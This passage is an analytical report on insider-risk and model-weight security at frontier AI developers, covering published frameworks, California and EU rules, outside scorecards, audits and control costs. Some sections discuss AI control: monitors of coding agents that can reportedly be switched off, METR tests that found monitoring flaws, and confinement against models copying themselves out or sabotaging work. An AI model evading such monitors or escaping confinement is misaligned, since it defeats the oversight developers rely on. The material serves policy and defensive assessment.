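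| Anthropic, policy and Risk Reports, 2026 | Those without access to systems that process weights | Ten, including second-person approval and egress limits | ASL-3 | Commitment to maintain; wider protection only recommended |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not specified | Need-to-know access, temporary permissions | Its own "High" standard | Commitment |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Insiders in general, from SL3 upward | Left to the RAND levels | SL2 to SL4, depending on the model | Recommendation |
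| Microsoft, February 2025 | Insiders in general | Weights restricted to a few teams | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | Commitment for high-risk models |
| Meta, February 2025 | Not specified | Access for a core team or a few experts | None | Commitment, with a feasibility condition for critical risk |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Cloud staff, in effect | Servers that operators cannot log in to | None | Commitment |
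| xAI, August 2025 | Not specified | — | Motivated non-state actors | Statement of current practice |

DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, had published no comparable framework by the end of 2025.

We know that Anthropic excludes insiders with access to weights only because the company defined its terms. Competitors that never mention these insiders have not promised to stop them either.

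### What California makes companies publish

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic released its version on December 19, 2025, and was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

The law requires a developer to describe its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties." This clause covers sabotage as well as theft because it includes modification. However, the law sets no minimum level of protection, and the clause doesn't cover algorithmic secrets.

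A developer also has to follow the framework it publishes, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes precise promises more valuable to the public but riskier for the company, so the law may push companies toward vaguer wording. For example, a company that promises to review every download of weights within 24 hours breaks the law if a review takes 30 hours, but it probably wouldn't if it had promised only "appropriate monitoring."

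Anthropic keeps its Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says the framework covers how it protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. California can enforce only the promises in the framework, not any additional ones in the voluntary policy.

Developers may redact the published text to protect trade secrets or their own security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

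A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under that definition, a company would not have to report that an engineer had copied a model's weights for a rival if nobody was hurt.

### What the European code adds

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection." The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to its models.

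Under the security chapter, a signatory must name the kinds of attackers that it intends to stop, and these have to include "insider threats." The code then lists measures against insiders:

- background checks on employees and contractors who can reach unreleased weights, or might reasonably obtain access to them
- training staff to recognize and report insider threats
- checking training data for signs of tampering
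- confining models so that they cannot copy themselves out or sabotage the company's work

A company can use other measures if they achieve the same aims. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers, based mainly on this chapter.

The background checks apply to the people Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes. The two are compatible, because a company can vet an engineer without claiming it could stop her. But a signatory whose security goal covers only employees without access to weights would struggle to argue that it had addressed insider threats in the code's sense.

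The code also requires companies to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office, normally within five days of learning of them. The engineer in the California example could therefore trigger a report even though nobody was hurt, but the report would not be public. Companies also give the AI Office their full safety framework, but publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

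### What stays secret

None of the companies in the table is known to publish figures that would show whether its insider-risk program works. The missing information includes:

- how many insider incidents the company found in a year, how long detection took and how many people it dismissed as a result
- how many people work on insider risk
- how many applicants or contractors failed vetting, and how often checks during employment found an undeclared conflict
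- how many employees can reach model weights
- how often testers posing as malicious employees succeeded

The closest disclosure to a team size is in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, where the company said it expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5% to 10% of employees to work on security or related tasks. At 5,300 employees, that would be 265 to 530 people, most of whom would presumably not work on insider risk. Version 3.0 does not include the figure.

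Anthropic's reporting on its AI agents shows that companies can publish figures on their monitoring. In February, Anthropic reported that the model monitoring its coding agents had caught 91% of 187 simulated subtle attacks. That monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week, and after further filtering a researcher read about 20 transcripts. Anthropic gave no comparable figures for its system for detecting malicious employees.

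Anthropic said it described its planned controls only in general terms because details would help attackers, which is the usual argument for secrecy. That is a strong reason to keep detection rules secret. If a thief knows that the software flags anyone who downloads more than 200 restricted documents in a day, she can take 190 a day and have more than 1,000 by the sixth day. A list of systems that nobody monitors would help her even more.

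A thief learns almost nothing useful from the fact that a company confirmed six incidents last year and took a median of 12 days to find them, so the risk of helping thieves is a weak argument for keeping such totals secret. A better objection is that the public would misread the numbers. If two companies each have ten thieves, and one catches nine while the other catches three, the company with the better program would report three times as many incidents and look worse.

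Publishing the results of staged thefts would avoid this problem, because the company knows how many thefts it staged. But a poor result might encourage a real thief. Instead, an independent reviewer could see the results and publish only a judgment. Similarly, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers, in certain cases, to receive a nearly complete Risk Report and comment publicly on the redactions.

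Withholding details from the public also does little to hide a company's weaknesses from its own staff. Anthropic promises to share the final, unredacted Risk Reports with its regular-clearance employees. This is a real safeguard because employees can object if the public version is misleading, but it also lets a malicious employee read the caveats about the controls meant to stop malicious insiders.

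## How outside assessors rate these programs

Outside assessors mostly grade written policies because AI companies publish few results from their insider-risk programs. Two scorecards compare companies across the industry. At a few companies, METR has read confidential material and tried to defeat the monitoring, but that work concerned AI models rather than staff. No assessor is known to have published a rating of any AI developer's insider-risk program as a whole.

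### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a report by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. They used public documents and news reports up to June 3, 2026, and a 35-question survey that included 16 questions about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the survey. Reviewers graded the domains they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

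| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

None of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators is specifically about insider risk. The internal monitoring indicator covers controls on misaligned models, not on staff. The user privacy indicator measures how well a company protects data from "extraction, exposure, or inappropriate use by models," so it is unclear whether an employee reading an ex-partner's chats would affect the grade. Protection against theft appears only as part of a broad indicator on how companies reduce risk. The institute concedes that it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting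 model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

The index has much more on whistleblowing, which is the subject of three of its four governance indicators. These cover how much of a company's reporting policy is public, how good the policy is, and whether staff can safely use it. Meta did reasonably well on the quality of its policy, but the index found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. In March 2025, for example, Meta won an arbitration order that barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive, from promoting a memoir critical of the company. The index found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and recommended that all three adopt and publicize a policy.

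Comparing a policy with what happened to people who spoke up is a sound method, but the evidence is already old. OpenAI received its C for governance before it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

The overall grade is a poor guide to insider risk. Each domain counts for a sixth of it, so raising a company's governance grade by a whole letter would add only 0.17 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. A company could get much better at catching thieves and keep the same grade if it published nothing about the improvement.

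### SaferAI's scores for security

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, examined a narrower set of documents in more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 51%.

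The table shows how seven of the companies did on three criteria about preventing theft of a model.

| Company | Describes its security measures | Shows that they meet its own goal | Plans outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% | 50% | None mentioned |
| Microsoft | 49% | 10% or less | None mentioned |
| Anthropic | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Meta | 10% | 10% or less | None mentioned |
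| xAI | 0% | 10% or less | None mentioned |
| Naver | 0% | 10% or less | None mentioned |

Amazon came first because its framework has nearly three pages on security and names specific encryption standards. Encryption does little to stop a researcher whose account can decrypt the file, and these scores don't separate insiders from outsiders. Amazon's lead therefore doesn't mean that its researchers would find theft harder than researchers at other companies would.

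A separate criterion measured how clearly each company defines the security it is aiming for. Meta scored 75%, partly for letting only a small number of experts access its most dangerous models, though it said little about how it would enforce the limit. OpenAI scored only 10% because it did not say how much security would be enough. G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, scored highest, at 90%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

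Anthropic's 40% rating is for version 2.2 of its policy, which has the footnote on insiders. The researchers credited it for detailed measures under the older ASL-2 standard, but found that it described ASL-3 security mostly by its intended outcomes. They finished their assessment before version 3.0 came out.

The method gives companies credit for having written commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether a commitment is any good or whether the company keeps it. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety documentation despite having promised to share its test results. The two scorecards also rank some companies differently. SaferAI put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind more than half a grade ahead of Meta.

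### What METR learned from the withheld examples

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) drew on Anthropic's internal version of its August report, which neither scorecard had. The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight" because they used only that report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company and says that none altered its conclusions.

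The section under review is about models that pursue goals their developer didn't intend. It is also relevant to human insiders, because agent logs record employees' instructions too. Anthropic argues in that section that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment (which would presumably include an employee secretly training a model to misbehave) is low.

Anthropic concluded in a report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a rather weak endorsement, because their main reason for reassurance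 weakens as models become more capable.

The public version of the report says there are simple ways to turn off the monitoring of AI agents, but it omits the details to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. Examples Anthropic withheld from the public led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A general caveat can be accurate and still leave readers too optimistic, because it omits how easy the workaround is. The 91% detection rate that Anthropic reported for one monitor in February means little if an employee can switch the monitor off first. Outsiders know that the public evidence is too favorable, but they can't tell by how much because the examples remain secret. They have some reason to be equally cautious about Anthropic's controls on model weights, where the company also withheld caveats.

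### Tests of monitoring, and who controls the results

METR has also tested some controls directly. Early in 2026, its tester probed Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents. In October, METR said a similar exercise at OpenAI had uncovered several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Both tests found problems the companies had not already dealt with, which is a good reason to test staff monitoring the same way.

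Assessors may see evidence that the public doesn't. In its report on the February and March pilot at four companies, METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. But when METR studied in November how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

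Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would work inside Anthropic, check whether it follows its safety commitments, and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that whatever authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. SE Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

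The objection about authority is hard to answer because a bank can't send its supervisors home after an unwelcome finding. The social ties are also a concern, but METR's published criticisms of Anthropic and OpenAI suggest those ties haven't kept METR quiet. More access would also give METR a better chance of finding problems, even if it couldn't force a company to fix them.

### Did Anthropic meet its own security standard?

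In November 2025 a critic argued in public that Anthropic was breaking its own security policy. The argument has four premises:

1. Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promised that its model weights would be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, among other attackers.
2. Amazon and Google run Anthropic's models in their data centers, and Microsoft was about to, so copies of the weights are stored or processed there.
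3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its own espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.

If all four are true, Anthropic broke its promise even if nobody ever attempts the theft.

Nobody in the exchange denied that the weights are in these data centers. Anthropic's deputy security chief said that ASL-3 protections apply in every cloud environment, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners.

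The main disagreement was over what Anthropic had promised. Another Anthropic employee replied that people with access at a cloud provider count as sophisticated insiders, whom the May 2025 footnote excludes. He cited CISA's definition of an insider, which includes vendors. The critic answered that the policy lists "internal employees" among the attackers it covers, and that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while most readers would expect 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners were authorized to access the weights.

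The footnote excludes people with access to *systems that process* model weights, but in that reply the employee also said he had understood it to mean people authorized to access the weights themselves. He didn't know why the policy used the other wording. By his reading, a data-center manager who can reach the machines but has no permission to open the weights isn't excluded, so Anthropic's promise to stop corporate spies would still apply to that manager.

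A defender of the cloud companies disputed the claims about physical access, arguing that standing next to a server doesn't let anyone read what is on it. He cited Amazon's Nitro servers, whose design the security firm NCC Group had reviewed without finding gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. The critic replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking into it. He also pointed to a paper in which Anthropic describes what a data center would need to protect a model against such attacks, which he took as a sign that current data centers fall short.

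Others thought the scenario far-fetched, because a theft would be a crime and could hurt the company behind it far more than it helped. The critic himself estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worthwhile within a year. But a low chance of an attack only makes a broken promise less dangerous, and doesn't show that Anthropic kept its promise.

Each reading of the footnote creates a problem for Anthropic. If it excludes everyone at a cloud provider who can reach the machines, the standard covers much less than a reader would expect. If it excludes only people authorized to access the weights, Anthropic has to show that others who can reach the machines couldn't steal the weights. The critic is fairly convincing on the wording but hasn't proven his claim about physical access. An independent tester with permission to attack a server running the model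 could settle that claim, but public documents can't.

The Anthropic employee said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. The critic was mainly concerned with whether people can predict what Anthropic will do from its policy. He did not think the company's security choices were especially reckless.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

Another way to judge these programs is by their results. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no company or government is known to have confirmed one in the year since. Neither of the main insider cases of 2026, the Alfozan case and the misuse of Anthropic's API key, is known to have involved a theft of weights.

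This record is mildly encouraging. Frontier models have been valuable for several years, and a thief who sold or published one would probably attract attention. But a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret, and the developer might never notice. If each theft had a 30% chance of becoming public, two thefts would both stay secret about half the time. Even a theft that the developer discovered could stay secret, because neither California's reporting rule nor the EU's would necessarily make it public.

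The record also covers only weights. Li's reported admissions and Ding's conviction show that insiders can take code and designs from major AI developers, so a clean record on weights is weak evidence that a company protects its methods well.

### RAND's options for enforcing standards

An assessor that depends on a company's goodwill can't require it to share anything. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for alternatives in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study. They examined seven US security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. They outlined three ways to enforce security standards on AI developers and a fourth that relies on cooperation. The last two columns give their ratings.

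| Approach | Who takes part | How outsiders check | If a company fails | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | All high-risk developers | Audits, inspections, government penetration tests, whistleblower reports | Penalties or suspension of operations | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want government business | Outside audits, vulnerability scans | Loss of authorization | Medium | Medium |
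| Certification by industry | Volunteers | Outside audits, vulnerability scans | Loss of certification | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Volunteers | No formal regime | No formal penalty | Low | Low |

For insider risk, how assessors check a program may matter more than who runs the regime. A vulnerability scan looks for faults such as outdated software, but an engineer with valid permissions doesn't need to exploit them. An audit could find her excess permissions only if the auditor looked for them. Penetration testers, who are paid to break in, could start with an ordinary employee's account and see how far they get. Whistleblowers could tell a regulator about a control that exists only on paper. Only government enforcement includes both penetration tests and whistleblower reports, and it would also cost companies the most.

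Self-regulation includes one idea aimed directly at insiders, giving AI developers more access to the government's personnel vetting programs. This could help with checks that private employers can't carry out themselves, but it would mainly protect companies that chose to use the programs.

Mitch and colleagues think strict government standards may be justified if frontier AI could cause catastrophe, and lighter arrangements if the danger is more modest.

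### What an audit with access would examine

A framework can show that a company requires a second person to approve access to model weights, but not whether that person ever refuses. To find out, an auditor would need the company's records:

- **Permissions.** She could compare the list of accounts that can reach the weights with their owners' current jobs, and count the permissions that nobody has used for 90 days.
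- **Approvals.** She could read a sample of requests and see how often the second person asked a question or refused.
- **Departures.** For a sample of former employees, she could check when their access ended and whether anyone searched their logs before they left.
- **Conversation logs.** She could match each sampled view of a user's chat to a case that was open at the time.
- **Complaints.** She could follow employees who raised concerns and check whether the people they criticized had any say in what happened to them.
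- **Vendors.** She could inspect the vetting files for contractors and test the protections at cloud providers.

An outside assessor should choose the samples herself, because the company might pick its tidiest files. The samples needn't be large. If 5% of departing employees kept an account they should have lost, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Records show only what the company noticed, so the auditor should also stage some thefts with harmless files. She could copy them to a personal cloud account or a USB drive, or photograph them on a screen with her phone, without warning the analysts who handle the alerts. A perfect score in a small test wouldn't prove that the program is excellent, because a program that catches three-quarters of such attempts would catch all ten in a ten-attempt test about 6% of the time.

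Companies can fairly object that an auditor with so much access would herself be an insider. They would have to vet her, log her searches and limit what she could take away. But she could do most of the work using only permission lists, case numbers and times, without seeing training methods or opening files of model weights.

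## Which controls to build first, and what they cost in speed and trust

No fast-growing company can introduce every control at once. Controls are easiest to add when the company is small, but they also seem least necessary then. A company of 100 people may have little worth stealing, most of its employees know one another, and an engineer who spends a month on access rules loses that month of work on the product.

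Access reviews take much longer if a company waits until it has grown to start them. Suppose it takes five minutes to check whether an employee still needs a particular permission. Reviewing 100 people with five permissions each takes about 42 hours. Reviewing 5,000 people with 30 permissions each takes 12,500 hours, or about six years of one person's work, which is 300 times as long for a workforce 50 times as large. People also resent losing access they have always had more than never getting it.

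OpenAI seems to have missed the chance to add controls while doing so was still easy. Employees took security concerns to top executives and the board before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, AsiaOne reports, and the company had only about 375 employees a few months later. Some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (The Star, 2024) reports that executives told staff in April 2023 that a hacker had stolen company information. The executives did not inform the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual, but some employees feared that China could steal the company's technology next.

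By 2026 the work had become an emergency. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a security sprint that involved more than 250 people, used nearly five years of staff time each week, and took precedence over everything except critical business operations. Staff were looking for software flaws rather than dishonest employees, but adding insider controls late would disrupt many of the same systems and teams. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in protection against insiders and other attackers, and that its recent actions show that its security program is working.

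### What an approval costs

If *n* people each make *k* requests a day, and each request takes *t* minutes of staff time, the cost in full-time employees is

*n* × *k* × *t* / 480

because an eight-hour day has 480 minutes. Two ten-minute approvals a day for 500 researchers therefore consume about 21 full-time people (500 × 2 × 10 / 480). If the rule covers only the 20 people who handle model weights, it consumes 0.8 of a person.

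Those 21 people would cost about $5.5 million to $8 million a year at the base salary OpenAI advertises for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, which is $266,000 to $385,000. A company could spend the same money on 21 detection engineers, who would probably do more for its security.

Waiting for approvals can take more work time than the approvals themselves. If a researcher loses half an hour of useful work waiting for each answer, the daily total for 500 people rises from 21 to 83 person-days. For the 20 who handle weights, it is only about three. Keeping an approver on duty would remove much of the wait. Applying the rule to all 500 also protects less well, because approvers face 1,000 requests a day instead of 40 and will examine each one less carefully.

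Many controls take almost none of a researcher's time, such as logging access to sensitive systems, letting unused permissions expire and capping how fast data can leave the weight servers. In 2026 Anthropic began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic. It also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from the expected weights, which could help expose an insider who had secretly replaced a model. So far, the signing has caught one harmless glitch.

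A company can also measure how much a rule would disrupt work before enforcing it. Google did this after hackers broke into its network in 2009, when it already had about 20,000 employees. It spent years replacing a system that trusted anyone on the office network with one that checked each person and device. Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer's 2014 paper on the project, which Google called BeyondCorp, describes a simulator that at first only recorded which connections the new rules would have blocked. Google could then fix those cases before cutting anybody off. An AI developer could test an approval rule the same way for a month and count how many approvals it would have required.

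### A plan for 100, 1,000 and 5,000 people

The plan below is an illustration, not an industry standard. It assumes that the company trains models worth stealing by the time it has 100 employees.

| Headcount | What to build | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 | A list of the most sensitive assets and who can reach them; logs that staff cannot erase; expiring permissions; a second approver for weights; written rules on confidentiality, outside contacts and reporting concerns | One security engineer, part of a lawyer's time |
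| About 1,000 | Log searches for everyone who leaves; alerts for a few clearly risky acts; case-based access to users' conversations; minimum vetting for vendors; staged thefts to test detection | A small team with named contacts in HR and legal |
| About 5,000 | Behavioral baselines; AI help with triage; repeated checks for the most sensitive jobs; separate environments for the most dangerous models; internal audits that report to the board | Detection engineers, investigators and auditors |

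The list of assets and the logs come first because alerts depend on them. Software can't flag unusual access to restricted documents until somebody has decided which documents are restricted, and an analyst can't resolve an alert without knowing who owns the system. OpenAI ran into this problem early in its sprint, when people had to find the right team for each security flaw themselves. The company also paused routing reports until it got better at removing duplicates, which made up 37% of findings. But other work can start before the list is complete. OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, while it was still mapping its systems.

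Logging also has to start early because a company cannot recreate records it never kept. If it starts logging only when it reaches 1,000 employees and later suspects one of its first engineers, it will have no logs of what she did in her first years.

Departure checks come before behavioral analytics because they take little staff time and cover a period of known risk. If a tenth of 1,000 employees leave each year and searching each one's logs takes two hours, the checks take 200 hours a year, about a tenth of one analyst's time. A search on the day Xuechen Li resigned from xAI would have covered his alleged upload. Behavioral software that wrongly flags 1% of honest employees a month would produce about 120 false alarms a year at the same 1,000-person company.

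Rules come before investigations because a company can't fairly punish an employee for breaking a rule it never wrote down.

AI triage comes late because a company needs past investigations to test the model against. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that AI now handles almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person sees them. But he advises other organizations to start by having a model review alerts that people have already resolved, with read-only access to the logs, while humans make every decision. Later the model can sort live alerts, and eventually it can close narrowly defined false alarms by itself.

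Audits can grow in the same way. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of governance, of the systems around a model and of the model itself. It rates governance audits as the least costly and disruptive, with findings that stay valid longest. Audits of access controls and logging rank in the middle on all three measures. A company of 100 people could therefore have a director check once a year whether staff follow the written rules, and leave technical audits until it is larger.

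Fast-growing companies have little time between stages. If a control takes a year to build and headcount doubles every year, the company has to start building it at 2,500 people to have it ready for the 5,000-person stage, or at about 1,700 if headcount triples. Anthropic went from the second stage to the third in 21 months.

Headcount is only a rough guide to which controls to build first. A 100-person company that holds one of the world's most capable models needs strict protection for its weights immediately, but it can build behavioral baselines later.

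### What OpenAI hired for, from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's job advertisements give a rough picture of how it built up its insider-risk program. By May 2024, the company had posted an advertisement for an insider-risk investigator, which cited its promise to the White House ten months earlier to invest in insider-threat safeguards. The job required at least three years' experience and covered almost everything, from developing warning indicators and investigating suspicious activity to training staff and overseeing data loss prevention.

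By September 2024 OpenAI was also looking for someone to research insider risk in public sources. Around New Year 2025 it advertised for an *Insider Risk Investigator* with at least five years' experience, and by April it was advertising a similar job in New York, *Technical Insider Risk Investigator*. It apparently renamed the technical role later, because its posting for an *Insider Risk Detection Engineer* still describes the job as a technical investigator's.

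The detection and response engineer, advertised in about late 2025, would automate detection and investigation and "balance preventative controls with user friction." In about February 2026, OpenAI advertised for a *Senior Global Security Investigator* to lead complex, long-running investigations for $383,000 to $500,000 a year. In July 2026, it listed a *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator* role covering unreleased products.

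OpenAI's job advertisements broadly match the plan. It advertised for a generalist when it had around 1,000 employees, and for engineers to automate the work when it had several thousand. But advertisements are weak evidence, since OpenAI may have had insider-risk staff before May 2024, and they don't show that anyone was hired.

OpenAI did not follow the plan on rules. It dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024 and was advertising for an investigator by May, but did not publish its policy on raising concerns until October. According to the three safety researchers it dismissed in 2026, its rules on outside contacts were still unfinished that year.

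### Why Anthropic delayed its long-range projects

In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a goal of starting one to three ambitious security projects. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists the candidates, several of which dealt directly with insiders:

- continuous vetting of people in high-risk jobs
- software that learns normal behavior and adapts as work changes
- extra protection for the company's most valuable algorithmic secrets
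- a system that would let staff use models only through an interface, without touching the weights

For this program, Anthropic chose the work on verifying model outputs and a small prototype of a research environment under extreme security, including isolated networks. It did not select the insider projects, though it may be pursuing them elsewhere.

On May 5, ten days before the first phase of the secure environment was due, Anthropic moved the deadline to September 30. It wanted the staff to work instead on a broader effort to harden its systems through many smaller improvements, which it said would do more for safety. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

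The decision supports putting ordinary controls before exotic ones. An isolated network does little good if former employees keep their accounts. But postponing long projects is risky too. Some systems take years to change, and a company that always chooses the quicker improvement will never start on them. Anthropic partly avoided this risk by delaying the prototype rather than canceling it.

By October, Anthropic said it had broadly achieved the substance of the project. It had looked at the systems that would take longest to change, listed the controls it would need and begun introducing them. It had spent most of its effort testing how much productivity researchers would lose, and had not focused on physical security. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. This fits its doubts in May, because a system that only answers requests is easier to isolate than one where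 researchers constantly bring in new code and data. The company has not published the productivity results, which would be among the best evidence on how much strict security slows research.

Critics can fairly question the value of a plan that the company can postpone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so the arrangement depends on trust. Anthropic published the new date, its reasons and the old version of the goal, so outsiders could see the delay, but they still have to trust its claim that the other work was more valuable.

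### The argument over speed

The argument for locking down AI companies now is that the danger is growing faster than the defenses. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts frontier developers at about SL3 on RAND's scale, too low to stop a capable state. That rating may be too high for insider threats, since Anthropic doesn't claim it could stop employees who can reach the weights. Stolen weights can't be recovered. OpenAI's executives reportedly did not act on a warning from two employees about poor monitoring of model tests. Outside researchers also found flaws that exposed employees' messages and could have exposed code and users' chats, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded their findings.

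Opponents of a lockdown fear it would make a company lose its lead. According to EconoTimes, people who spoke to Reuters said extra controls take engineering time, slow work and could complicate plans to go public. If a careful company falls behind, a less careful one may build the most capable models.

How far this justifies weak controls depends on the size of the slowdown. The broad approval rule takes 4% of each researcher's day, or about two weeks of progress a year if progress keeps pace with researchers' time. If a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, the rule would have to cut the yearly chance of such a theft by about eight percentage points to make up for that lost time, which is a lot to expect from one control. The narrow rule would need to cut it by only a third of a percentage point. These figures count only the company's own interests. If a stolen model could help someone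 build a biological weapon, stricter rules are worth more to everyone else than to the company.

Strict rules may also drive people away. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing OpenAI and society for very capable AI, left in October 2024 after more than six years. He said he wanted fewer constraints and that OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could publish, according to Fortune (2024). His case shows only that some researchers will give up a senior job over limits on publication, since he wasn't objecting to limits on internal access. Lax security can also drive people away, and nobody has published figures comparing how many staff leave for each reason.

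The fear about internal scrutiny is harder to dismiss. Abdullahi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* that OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers raised questions about AI oversight and independent testing. If employees can't tell a confidentiality rule from a ban on criticism, some will keep quiet about dangers as well as secrets.

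But scrutiny and security often depend on the same people, so a lockdown that frightens them makes the company less secure. The OpenAI employees who went to the board before ChatGPT launched were asking for tighter security, and so were Aschenbrenner in his memo and the two who complained about model tests.

The case for acting immediately is strong for model weights and the most dangerous internal models, because strict rules there affect few people. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends starting with internal models that pose more risk than the company's best public one, such as models without safety guardrails and models trained to misbehave for experiments. The company could also test stronger security on these models before extending it to others. The case for restricting all research is much weaker, because that would affect hundreds of people and leave fewer of them able to spot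 mistakes.

### Keeping employees' trust

A company can tell staff what it monitors without telling a thief how to avoid detection. A one-page notice could list which systems the company logs, who can search the logs, how long they are kept and what prompts a person to review someone's activity, but leave out the thresholds that trigger alerts. The company should publish the notice before monitoring starts, because employees who discover the monitoring by accident will wonder what else the company records.

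*Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that security proposals that ignore implementation costs lead to inertia. It recommends surveying staff about what they want from a more secure workplace and how new rules would affect the work they choose to do. A survey might show that researchers will accept a ban on phones in one laboratory but not a two-day wait for a dataset. The company doesn't have to follow every preference, but it can often choose the less irritating of two equally effective controls.

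Rules should also apply to executives, who know the company's most valuable plans. If the chief executive can open any file without approval, an attacker who takes over that one account can too, and employees will reasonably suspect that the rules exist to control them. A subordinate may find it hard to refuse the chief executive, so someone who can go directly to the board should decide on the chief executive's requests. The board should also receive a list of every exception granted to an executive.

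Sharing safety documents internally lets employees check what the company tells the public. At Anthropic, for example, a security engineer can challenge the published explanation for a stalled project if they know it stalled for a different reason. To limit the damage from a leak, a company could share its goals, deadlines and reasons with all employees but restrict instructions for bypassing a control to the people fixing it.

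OpenAI told its employees about the 2023 theft, and about 15 months later two people anonymously described it to the press. A company that tells its staff about an incident should assume that the public will eventually hear about it, and be ready to explain why it did or did not go to the police.

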